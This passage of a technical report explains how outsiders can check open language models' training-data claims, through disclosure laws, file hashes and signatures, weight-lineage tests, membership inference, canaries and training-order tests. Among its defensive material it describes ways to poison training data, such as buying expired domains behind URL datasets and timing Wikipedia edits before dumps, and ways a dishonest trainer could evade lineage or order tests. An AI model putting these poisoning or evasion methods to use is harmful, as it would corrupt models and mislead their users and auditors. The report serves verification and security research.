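The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the summary. For community projects, the scale of training matters more than this exemption, because the Commission's guidelines presume that a language model is general-purpose, and so covered by these rules, if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.5 × 10²³ for Olmo 3 7B, which is above the threshold, and about 2.4 × 10²¹ for Open-1B, which is far below it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of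 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law, AB 2013, has no threshold for company size, so it applies to smaller developers too. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a newsletter article, explains that since 1 January 2026 developers have had to post a summary of their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians. The law covers free systems and releases going back to January 2022, and it has no general exemption for open weights. People who substantially modify someone else's system also count as developers, which can include those whose fine-tuning materially changes how the system performs. In the EU, the guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its provider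 only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model may therefore have to post a summary under California's law but not under the EU's.

AB 2013 lists 12 topics that developers must disclose. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains protected or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. Developers must also give the dates of collection and first use and say whether they used synthetic data. The topics cover most of what a verifier needs, but only in outline. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, and the topics include neither the names of teacher models nor version identifiers.

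The law's future is uncertain because xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging it in court. The company argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and would unconstitutionally take its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what limits there are on the state's power to demand information. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the disclosure duty remained in force. A ruling for xAI on this appeal would give the company temporary relief but would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

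The law contains no penalties of its own, so any penalties would come from other statutes. According to an analysis for the state legislature, the most likely one is California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

### What summaries hide

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Will Orr objects that such laws aim at the wrong thing. Orr first complains that the early disclosures are vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a list that would fit almost any large model.

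Orr's second complaint would apply even to detailed disclosures. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why someone put it there or what they rejected. Dataset makers work by trial and error but afterwards document the work as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't see where the makers could have chosen differently. Orr's example is web crawlers, whose operators decide which pages to fetch first and how to find new ones. Research on crawlers suggests that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions, but a summary that said "web data" would include none of this.

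This matters for covert influence as well as accountability. Someone who wants a model to favour one view may be able to do so without planting any text, by adjusting a quality filter to discard more of the text on the other side. Every document left in the corpus would be harmless in itself.

Ai2's practice partly answers the objection. Because the institute publishes the pool as well as the mix, a verifier can compare the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool with the 3.15 billion in the training mix, repeats included, and look for patterns in what the team left out. The comparison doesn't show the team's reasons, and it misses anything discarded before the text reached the pool. It also needs the documents themselves, which neither law requires anyone to publish. Orr's argument is therefore strongest when summaries are used as a substitute for data, and weaker when the public would otherwise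 know nothing about a model.

Many open-weight models come close to the latter kind, and for them a compulsory summary may be the only account of their data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* argues that withholding this information harms researchers, auditors and the people a model affects, because they need it to understand the model. xAI told the appeals court in its filings that competitors could use even an incomplete description of its sources to decide which data to gather. If that is right, a summary would probably also help someone checking what a model was trained on.

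A summary also commits the trainer to claims that a verifier can check. If a trainer declares that collection ended in June 2025, but the model can describe in detail an event from that September, either the date is wrong or the trainer used undeclared data. A verifier can also compare the Californian summary with the European one, the dataset card and the technical report, and ask the trainer to explain any differences. A false statement in a summary required by law may lead to enforcement action, whereas a false dataset card usually does only some damage to its author's reputation.

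These comparisons can catch trainers who are careless or whose disclosures contradict each other, but they can't detect a consistent lie. If Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 on 250 additional documents without disclosing them, every card would read as it does now, and the totals would still agree.

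## Confirming that the files and the base model are the ones declared

A dataset card can stay the same while the files behind it change, so the verifier has to establish exactly which files the trainer's claims refer to. The verifier also has to check who published those files and which model the training started from. These checks involve no training and, apart from the download, take little computing.

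The verifier should hash every file in a model release, because the model's behavior depends on the tokenizer, the settings and the template that formats conversations as well as the weights. If the model is hosted on a hub, the verifier should also record the identifier of the repository's saved state, as for a dataset.

### One hash for a whole corpus

A corpus can have thousands of files and hundreds of millions of documents. A Merkle tree reduces them to a single hash and still lets a verifier check one piece alone. Suppose a trainer splits a corpus into four files, or shards, S1 to S4. H is a hash function, and ‖ means writing one value after another. The trainer hashes each shard, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

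- h1 = H(S1), h2 = H(S2), h3 = H(S3), h4 = H(S4)
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- R = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The last value, R, is the root. If someone deletes a comma from S3, h3 changes, which changes h34, which changes R. Publishing R therefore commits the trainer to all four shards and their order.

A verifier who has R and wants to check only S3 needs two other hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes S3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with R. The trainer doesn't have to share the other three shards. Doubling the number of pieces adds only one hash to the check, so for a tree over the 332 million documents of Open-1B's corpus, 29 hashes would be enough to check any one document. At 32 bytes per hash, that is less than a kilobyte.

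The proofs of absence that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose require the trainer to sort the tree's entries. In the simplest version, the trainer shows the two neighbouring entries that the text would fall between. In their tests, building a tree over 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. But a hash matches only exact copies, so a proof that a chapter is absent is still valid if the corpus contains the same chapter with one extra space.

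### Signatures and public logs

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who published them. An impostor can post a false model along with its correct hash. Publishers can deal with this by signing their files with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature.

The format for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. The list can include datasets, and *Sentry* (2025) also applies signing to both datasets and models.

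Publishers can lose private keys, and thieves can steal them. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids this problem by using each key only briefly. The publisher goes through four steps:

1. The publisher logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft.
2. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links them to the account for a short time, such as ten minutes.
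3. The software signs the list of hashes with the private key, which the publisher then no longer needs.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log and returns a proof that the entry is there.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones unnoticed. It is itself a Merkle tree, so proving that an entry is in it works like the check of S3. Anyone can still sign a harmful model, but they can't do it in secret. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a model in a company's name. The company can discover this from the log if somebody there is watching it.

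The verifier runs `model_signing verify` with the model's location, the signature file, the account that should have signed, and the service that account belongs to. The program hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the signed list, and checks the signature. The verifier must learn the right account from somewhere other than the download page, because an impostor can validly sign their own model with their own account.

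Hashing the files takes up nearly all of the verification time. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues took about one second to hash the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B and 32 minutes to hash the 2.3 terabytes of the 405-billion-parameter version. Checking the signature added about six milliseconds.

The harder problem is finding a signature to check. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle, Google's hub, has integrated the format. Hugging Face offers an older method, signed commits, but fewer than 2% of its models used it, according to two studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. Even when a publisher signs a model, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that users have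 to set up the check on download themselves. For a typical community model, the verifier will probably have only hashes and the name of the uploading account.

A signature may also come from someone other than the trainer. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but not that the weights are the ones Meta released.

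### The copies people actually run

Many people who run a model on their own computer download a quantized copy, usually made by a third party. A signature on the original weights doesn't cover that copy. The third party can sign it, but could sign a tampered copy just as easily. To check that the copy was made from the original weights, a verifier has to quantize those weights again and compare the hashes of the two copies.

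In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Of the 198 with usable files, none included enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization exactly. All of them left out the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and rounding settings used to build the program that made the file. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148.

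The copies can still be reproduced in some cases. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories whose model cards were fairly complete. Using the cards alone, they reproduced none of the most common 4-bit files. They then added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the weights. With these, seven of eight files came out identical on a standard PC processor. They also found a compiler setting that made the results agree across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

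It is safer for a verifier to download the original weights and quantize them than to accept a copy that differs slightly from the expected one. Liu and Tsai found that changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit.

### When the corpus is a list of links

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the material itself, often for copyright or storage reasons. Even if the publisher hashes and signs the list and it never changes, the pages it points to can.

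Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could poison ten image datasets by buying expired website names. When a website's owner stops paying for its name, anyone can buy it. The new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will train on the new picture. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images with captions. The team bought some expired names, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

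Users can detect such a swap with content hashes. The dataset's maker hashes each picture when compiling the list, and the user hashes each download and discards any file whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the makers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks.

A file also fails its hash check after a harmless change, such as a site resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A verifier could be certain of those 1.1 million but couldn't use the hashes to recover the other two thirds of what an early user had trained on.

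Large text corpora such as Dolma 3, OpenWALDO and the one behind Open-1B mostly avoid this problem because they store the text. Code is a partial exception, because Stack-Edu, the source of Olmo 3's code, distributes identifiers for files in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, instead of the files themselves. The archive derives each identifier from the file's contents, so a changed file would no longer match its identifier.

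Storing the text doesn't help if someone tampered with it before the copy was made, because every hash of the copy will still be correct. Wikipedia, for example, publishes complete copies of itself on fixed dates and copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before its turn, and the copy will keep the edit even if a moderator removes it from the site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, though they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

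### Testing which model the weights came from

Many community models start from someone else's weights. If the trainer names the wrong base model, or falsely claims to have trained from scratch, the declared data D may be wrong by trillions of tokens. The verifier can test either claim by comparing the model's weights with those of the declared or suspected base model.

Simple comparisons can mislead about whether two models are related. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further, yet the two models' predictions differ more than those of some unrelated models. Earlier researchers also found that the plain distance between two models' weights was sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison into a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms.

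The test's null hypothesis, the assumption to be rejected, is that the two sets of weights are independent, which is the case when each model started from its own random numbers. Two models trained on identical data from different random starts therefore count as independent, and a model that learned only from another's outputs counts as independent of it.

The test relies on the hidden units inside each layer of a model. Each unit has its own set of weights, and the order of the units is arbitrary: swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Ordinary training doesn't move units around. If model B started from model A, unit 1 in B will usually still resemble unit 1 in A. If the models are independent, unit 1 in B is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in A than any other. For each layer, the test goes as follows:

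1. Measure how similar each unit in A is to each unit in B.
2. Pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between each unit's position in A and its partner's position in B. This is the statistic, and it equals 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models are independent.

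With only four units, there are 24 possible pairings, and only one matches every unit to its counterpart, so a perfect result would have a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units in each such layer, so a close match by chance is practically impossible. The last step combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. They developed a second version of the test for models of different designs and for trainers who try to hide a model's origin.

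| What was done to the model | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long further training | Llemma, trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2 | Detected, with a p-value too small for the software to represent |
| Pruning (removing layers and units) | Llama 3.2 3B, cut down from Llama 3.1 8B | Detected, and the second version showed which layers Meta had kept |
| Splicing in layers from another model | StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which contains parts of Mistral 7B | Shared parts detected |
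| Retraining one of these layers from scratch | Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 | Detected by the second version, whichever layer the team retrained |
| Different random start, same data | Two models trained on the Dolma corpus | Correctly treated as independent |

A dishonest trainer can defeat the first version by shuffling the units after training. The second version pairs the units twice, using two different sets of connections, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models.

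Models can also be merged by averaging their weights instead of splicing them. If all of them were fine-tuned from the same base, their units should still be in the same order, so the test should detect the base. This is an inference from how the test works, not a measured result.

The test can show that two models are related, but not whether one is the other's parent, child or sibling. It also requires a candidate model to compare against, so a verifier can rule out Llama and Qwen as the base of a model that was supposedly trained from scratch, but can't rule out an unpublished model. And if the trainer declares Qwen as the base but started from someone else's fine-tuned copy of Qwen, the test will still confirm the link to Qwen without revealing what the earlier fine-tuning added. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another lineage test, which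 uses the order of the training data instead.

### Cisco's tool and its study of Nemotron

Cisco has released a free program for this kind of check, the Model Provenance Kit. It runs on an ordinary processor and can compare two models or search for a model's closest relatives among about 150 base models. It first compares the models' configuration files, but a match there is weak evidence because unrelated models often share a design. It then combines five measurements of the weights into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin.

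Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it misjudged four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. The test set included merges of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning can produce. These are good results, but Cisco chose the pairs and was evaluating its own tool, so the error rate could be much higher when a trainer is trying to evade detection.

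*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) used the program to study Nemotron, a family of NVIDIA models. NVIDIA says in its documentation that it built some of them from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own weights. To see whether that history was still visible, the team found the models in a catalogue that were most similar to each Nemotron model and counted how many were Qwen models. They repeated this with a tool from a second company, VAIL, that compares how models respond to fixed inputs. Employees of both companies wrote the study, so each company was again testing its own product.

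| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen neighbours, Cisco (range) | Average share of Qwen neighbours, VAIL (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages fall in the expected order with both tools, which is reasonable evidence that traces of a base model survive further training by another company. The ranges matter more to a verifier judging a single model. With Cisco's tool, models built on Qwen and models built on NVIDIA's own weights both had one to five Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours, so a verifier can't use this count to tell which group a model belongs to. The count also leaves out neighbours that NVIDIA built from Qwen, because they are counted as NVIDIA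 models. Comparing the model directly with its declared base is a better check.

Chang and colleagues don't treat similarity as proof that one model descends from another. VAIL found more Qwen neighbours than expected around NVIDIA's own models. They suggest that shared training data or teacher models might explain this, but they can't separate that explanation from the effects of differences between the catalogues and methods. They also took each model's true base from NVIDIA's documentation, so the study can't show how often such documentation is false.

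### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. As Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show how the model was produced. Even if a trainer signs both the corpus and the weights, users have only the trainer's word that the weights were trained on that corpus, unless the trainer also made commitments during training.

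The OpenSSF group plans to let its signatures include details such as the sources of the training data. As with Sourcelume's records, the signature would show only who stated those details. To check whether they are true, a verifier needs evidence of what data the weights were trained on.

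## Testing finished weights for traces of particular texts

Training on a text makes a model slightly better at predicting it. A verifier can therefore measure how well the finished model predicts a text and judge whether that is better than expected for a text it has never seen. Researchers call this membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, because just knowing that someone appears in a set of hospital records can reveal something about them. A verifier can use the same tests as evidence about claims that a text was included in the training data or excluded from it.

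### Four ways to score a text

A language model gives a probability to each token of a text, based on the tokens before it. The loss of a text x with T tokens is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

L(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The simplest test flags a text x as training data when its loss L(x), the average negative natural log of the probabilities the model gives its tokens, is below some threshold. If every token had a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69. The test needs only the token probabilities, which anyone can compute from downloaded weights. But loss depends much more on how predictable a text is than on whether the model was trained on it. A standard software licence has a low loss even in a document that wasn't in the training data, and an odd poem may still have a high loss after the model has been trained on it.

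Min-K% probability uses the same access but looks only at the hardest tokens. If E is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities (20% is common), the score is

M(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E.

The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, and training on the text makes those words less surprising. A high score therefore counts as evidence that the model was trained on the text.

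A verifier can also correct for predictability by comparing the model with others. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which comes from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), requires many reference models, about half of them trained with x and half without. The verifier fits one bell curve to the losses on x in each group and calculates

Λ(x) = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x)),

which is how much more likely the observed loss is if the model trained on x. Suppose the losses average 2.98 with x and 3.00 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.03 in both groups. A loss of 2.95 is then about 2.4 times as likely if x was in the training data. LiRA needs the model's design, its training procedure, similar data, and enough computing power to train dozens of models. With a single reference model that never saw x, the verifier can still use the simpler reference ratio, L_ref(x)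 − L(x).

Dataset inference gives up on single texts and tests a whole collection. In its simplest form, the verifier pairs n suspect texts with n similar texts that the model certainly never saw, calculates the difference in score d for each pair, and tests whether the average difference is above zero:

t = mean(d) / (sd(d) / √n)

Differences too small to be informative for one text can become informative when combined across many. The verifier needs token probabilities and, most importantly, a fair set of comparison texts.

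### Results with fair comparisons

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5. A verifier who wants to accuse a trainer instead needs the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of training texts the test catches when the threshold is strict enough to flag only, say, 1% of unseen texts.

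Several early studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on language models, largely because of how they chose the texts. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones, so the two groups differed in date and subject. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, caught 94.7% of the training texts at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than any membership test on the same benchmark. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) took training and unseen texts from the same source, and most tests did little better than guessing.

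Wang and colleagues used the shuffled order of the training data to make a cleaner comparison. Using each Pythia model's checkpoint at step 97,000, they compared texts the model had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. At a 1% false-positive rate, random guessing would identify 1% of the training texts. For the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, the loss threshold identified 0.7% and Min-K% identified 0.6%.

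Such results could mean that training leaves no usable trace or that these tests are too weak to find one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 reference models. Under ordinary training conditions, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's AUC was 0.553.

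For a model with 140 million parameters, the team also listed the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores out of about 14 million, half of which were training texts. Of those listed, 713 were training texts and 287 were not. Counting all 1,000 as training texts gives a true-positive rate of 0.010% and a false-positive rate of 0.004%, so even the highest scores were only about 2.5 times as common among training texts as among the others. The verdict on many individual texts could also flip if the team retrained the model with a different random seed.

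The best evidence from 2026 comes from an experiment on Olmo 2 1B, a small model from Ai2. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining in Ai2's own data order. Before the run, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. Ai2's released model, trained from the same seed without any of these documents, served as an almost ideal reference.

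Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, and in 85.4% of pairs the document used in training gained more than the one left out. But this was rarely enough to identify a single document, partly because training on the new documents also changed the model's predictions for similar documents that weren't used, by amounts that varied widely.

| Model and texts | Test | True positives at 1% false positives |
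|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, pretraining text (Wang and colleagues) | Loss threshold | 0.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, pretraining text (Wang and colleagues) | Min-K% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 2 1B, documents seen once (Banaei and colleagues) | Best of the tests without a reference model | 1.6% |
| Olmo 2 1B, documents seen once (Banaei and colleagues) | Reference ratio, almost ideal reference | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2 1B, documents seen once (Banaei and colleagues) | The same, adjusted for noise in each document | 8.8% |
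| Olmo 2 1B, papers seen four times (Banaei and colleagues) | Reference ratio, almost ideal reference | 41% |
| Olmo 2 1B, papers seen eight times (Banaei and colleagues) | Reference ratio, almost ideal reference | 79% |

The figures in the last two rows are rough because each row is based on only about 100 pairs. Detection rates also varied with the kind of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the plain reference ratio detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

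In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on Olmo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests reached an average AUC of only 0.68. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers also use to evaluate models, was another exception, with the stronger tests averaging 0.88. On Olmo 3, five of these tests scored between 0.95 and 1.00. A verifier therefore has a better chance of showing that a trainer used such problems than that it used an ordinary web page. However, the comparison texts were problems from the same set that the models hadn't trained on, and few verifiers will have texts that match so well. For other sources, AUCs rose or fell by as much as 0.42 when Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts by quality, date and wording.

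### From a positive result to a probability

What a positive result is worth depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. If π is the probability that the text was in the training data before the test, the probability after a positive result is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take a test with rates of 5% and 1%, which is between the two best results for documents seen once. An author who already has good reason to suspect a trainer might start at 50%. A positive result raises this to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.005), or 83%. For a text with a prior probability of 1%, the result is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0099), or about 5%.

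A search for undeclared data starts from much lower probabilities. If a verifier ran this test on a million web pages, 250 of which the trainer had secretly used, it would flag about 12 of the 250 and about 10,000 pages that the trainer had not used. Repetition helps less than the table might suggest. Even for a paper repeated eight times in training, a positive result would raise a prior of 1% only to 44%.

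Collections are much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The verifier needs roughly (2.49/d)² pairs, where d is the average difference between partners divided by its standard deviation. The value of d was 0.71 with the almost ideal reference. It fell to 0.27 with an earlier published checkpoint, which is what most verifiers would have, and the number of pairs rose to 87.

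### The dispute over false positives

This arithmetic is only as reliable as the false-positive rate it uses. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't know that rate for a large commercial model. For a particular text x, the false-positive rate is the probability that the test would flag x if the trainer had trained the same model without it. Measuring this requires retraining the model many times on the same data with x removed. Outsiders don't know what the rest of the data was, and they couldn't afford the retraining even if they did.

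Zhang and colleagues object to all three substitutes that researchers have tried. One is to measure how often the test flags texts written after the model's training ended. Those texts differ from the training texts in date and subject, which misled users of WikiMIA. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after the training data's cut-off date. This removes most of the difference, but it works only for texts from a narrow period, and the trainer may have collected the source long before the stated date.

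The third method is to compare a published text with versions that its author never released, as Maini and colleagues proposed for dataset inference. The objection is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on any part of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because its training data included reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

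Banaei and colleagues measured the error that a poor comparison can cause. They compared sets of 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the model had trained on. The collection test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers look more like training data. Using larger sets of papers would not remove this error.

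The objection is strongest for open-weight models, and a verifier can do better with a fully open model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, an Ai2 run with the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the ideal reference, catching 3.7% of documents instead of 3.8% and needing 14 pairs instead of 13. A fully open release may also contain good comparison texts. If the unused ninth of Open-1B's published text is a random part of the shuffled corpus, a verifier could compare it with the rest to check whether the trainer used the declared text.

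Both methods assume that the published description of the data is largely true. If a trainer had secretly added thousands of other scientific papers, a reference model built from the declared data would not have been trained on them. The comparison might then flag papers that the trainer never used, although the positive result would still be a sign of some undeclared data.

### Planting evidence in advance

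Zhang and colleagues accept tests in which chance alone fixes the false-positive rate. One uses a canary, a meaningless string that someone plants in a text before publishing it. The owner of the text goes through four steps:

1. Make a list of N possible strings, such as random nine-digit numbers.
2. Choose one at random and publish it with the text, perhaps hidden in the page's code.
3. After the model comes out, calculate its loss on every string in the list and rank them from lowest to highest.
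4. Claim that the model trained on the text if the published string is among the first k.

If the model never saw the string, its ranking of the N candidate strings is independent of the owner's random choice. Only k of the N strings can be in the first k places, so the false-positive rate is at most k/N. With 1,000 strings and k = 10, it is at most 1%, whatever else the model trained on. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The owner should also commit to the choice beforehand, because otherwise they could pick a high-ranking string afterwards.

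A watermark spreads the random choice throughout the text. In one method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software that writes or rewrites the text favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to favour them. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference with high confidence when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. That may be a small share of a fine-tuning set, but no single author supplies that much of a pretraining corpus.

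*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark a text without changing its visible words. The text's owner inserts invisible characters in two patterns, a cue and a reply, and later checks whether a prompt containing the cue makes the model produce the reply. This check needs only the model's written output, not its probabilities. The owner repeats it with patterns that nobody published and ranks the results, so the bound k/N applies here too.

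In tests on two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters, the method detected 96.7% of cases without a false alarm. With as few as 40 marked documents, 4% of the fine-tuning set, the model produced the reply for more than 28% of documents. The marks survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, including Dolma's. But Li and colleagues did not design them to survive deliberate removal, and a trainer who suspected them could delete all invisible characters.

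Planted marks can support a claim that a text was in the training data, and they could also expose a broken promise to respect requests not to crawl. Someone who asks crawlers to stay away from a page could put a canary on it and later test whether a trainer ignored the request. Planted marks can't help with text that was circulating before anyone marked it.

For such text, the strongest evidence is verbatim extraction, in which the verifier gives the model a short prompt and the model continues with a long passage from the text. Lawsuits against AI companies have relied on such passages. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as at most about |P|/|U|, where |P| is the number of prompts the verifier tries and |U| is the number of plausible continuations. The passage must be long and unpredictable, because a model could count to twenty after "1 2 3 4" without having been trained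 on the text in question. With 50 tokens of original prose, |U| is so large that a chance match is practically impossible.

Extraction rarely succeeds. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 training texts that LiRA had ranked highest, and even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A match also can't show where the trainer got the passage, since the same words may appear on many pages.

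### Testing against the training order

Shuffling the training data is another random choice that most trainers already make. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues based a test on the shuffled order in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain. Similarly, a model retains recent training text best, but earlier text leaves traces too. If a model was trained on a corpus in the declared order, it should assign slightly higher probability to later texts than to earlier ones.

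For a sample of n training texts, the verifier takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each text and subtracts the same quantity from an unrelated model, to correct for how predictable the text is. The verifier then calculates the rank correlation ρ between the results and the texts' positions in training. If the model has no connection with that training run, the shuffled order is pure chance, and

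t = ρ · √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

follows a known distribution. This gives a p-value. The verifier needs no unseen comparison texts and no second training run, only the ordered data and the model's probabilities.

The correlations in the experiments were tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but the samples were large. A correlation of 0.01 over a million texts gives t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Olmo models against the training order of their base models. In all but six cases, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower.

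The test also exposed an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a well-known model that researchers had been using to study how training works. Its makers said they had trained it on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a public corpus, but its probabilities matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for trainers who suspect that someone else is using their model. A verifier who uses it to check the trainer can't simply trust the order of the training documents, because the trainer supplies it. A dishonest trainer could sort the declared documents by their loss after training and present the result as the original order. Publishing a hash of the order before training would prevent this. So would deriving the order from a short seed with standard code, as Gensyn did for Open-1B. A trainer could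 still try a million seeds and choose the best, but this would produce a p-value of around 10⁻⁶, far above 10⁻⁶⁰.

The signal may be weaker at the end of pretraining, when trainers usually reduce the size of each update towards zero. Banaei and colleagues found that documents seen early and late in that phase of Olmo 2's training left almost equally strong traces in the finished model. The early documents had a larger effect at first, but it faded more.

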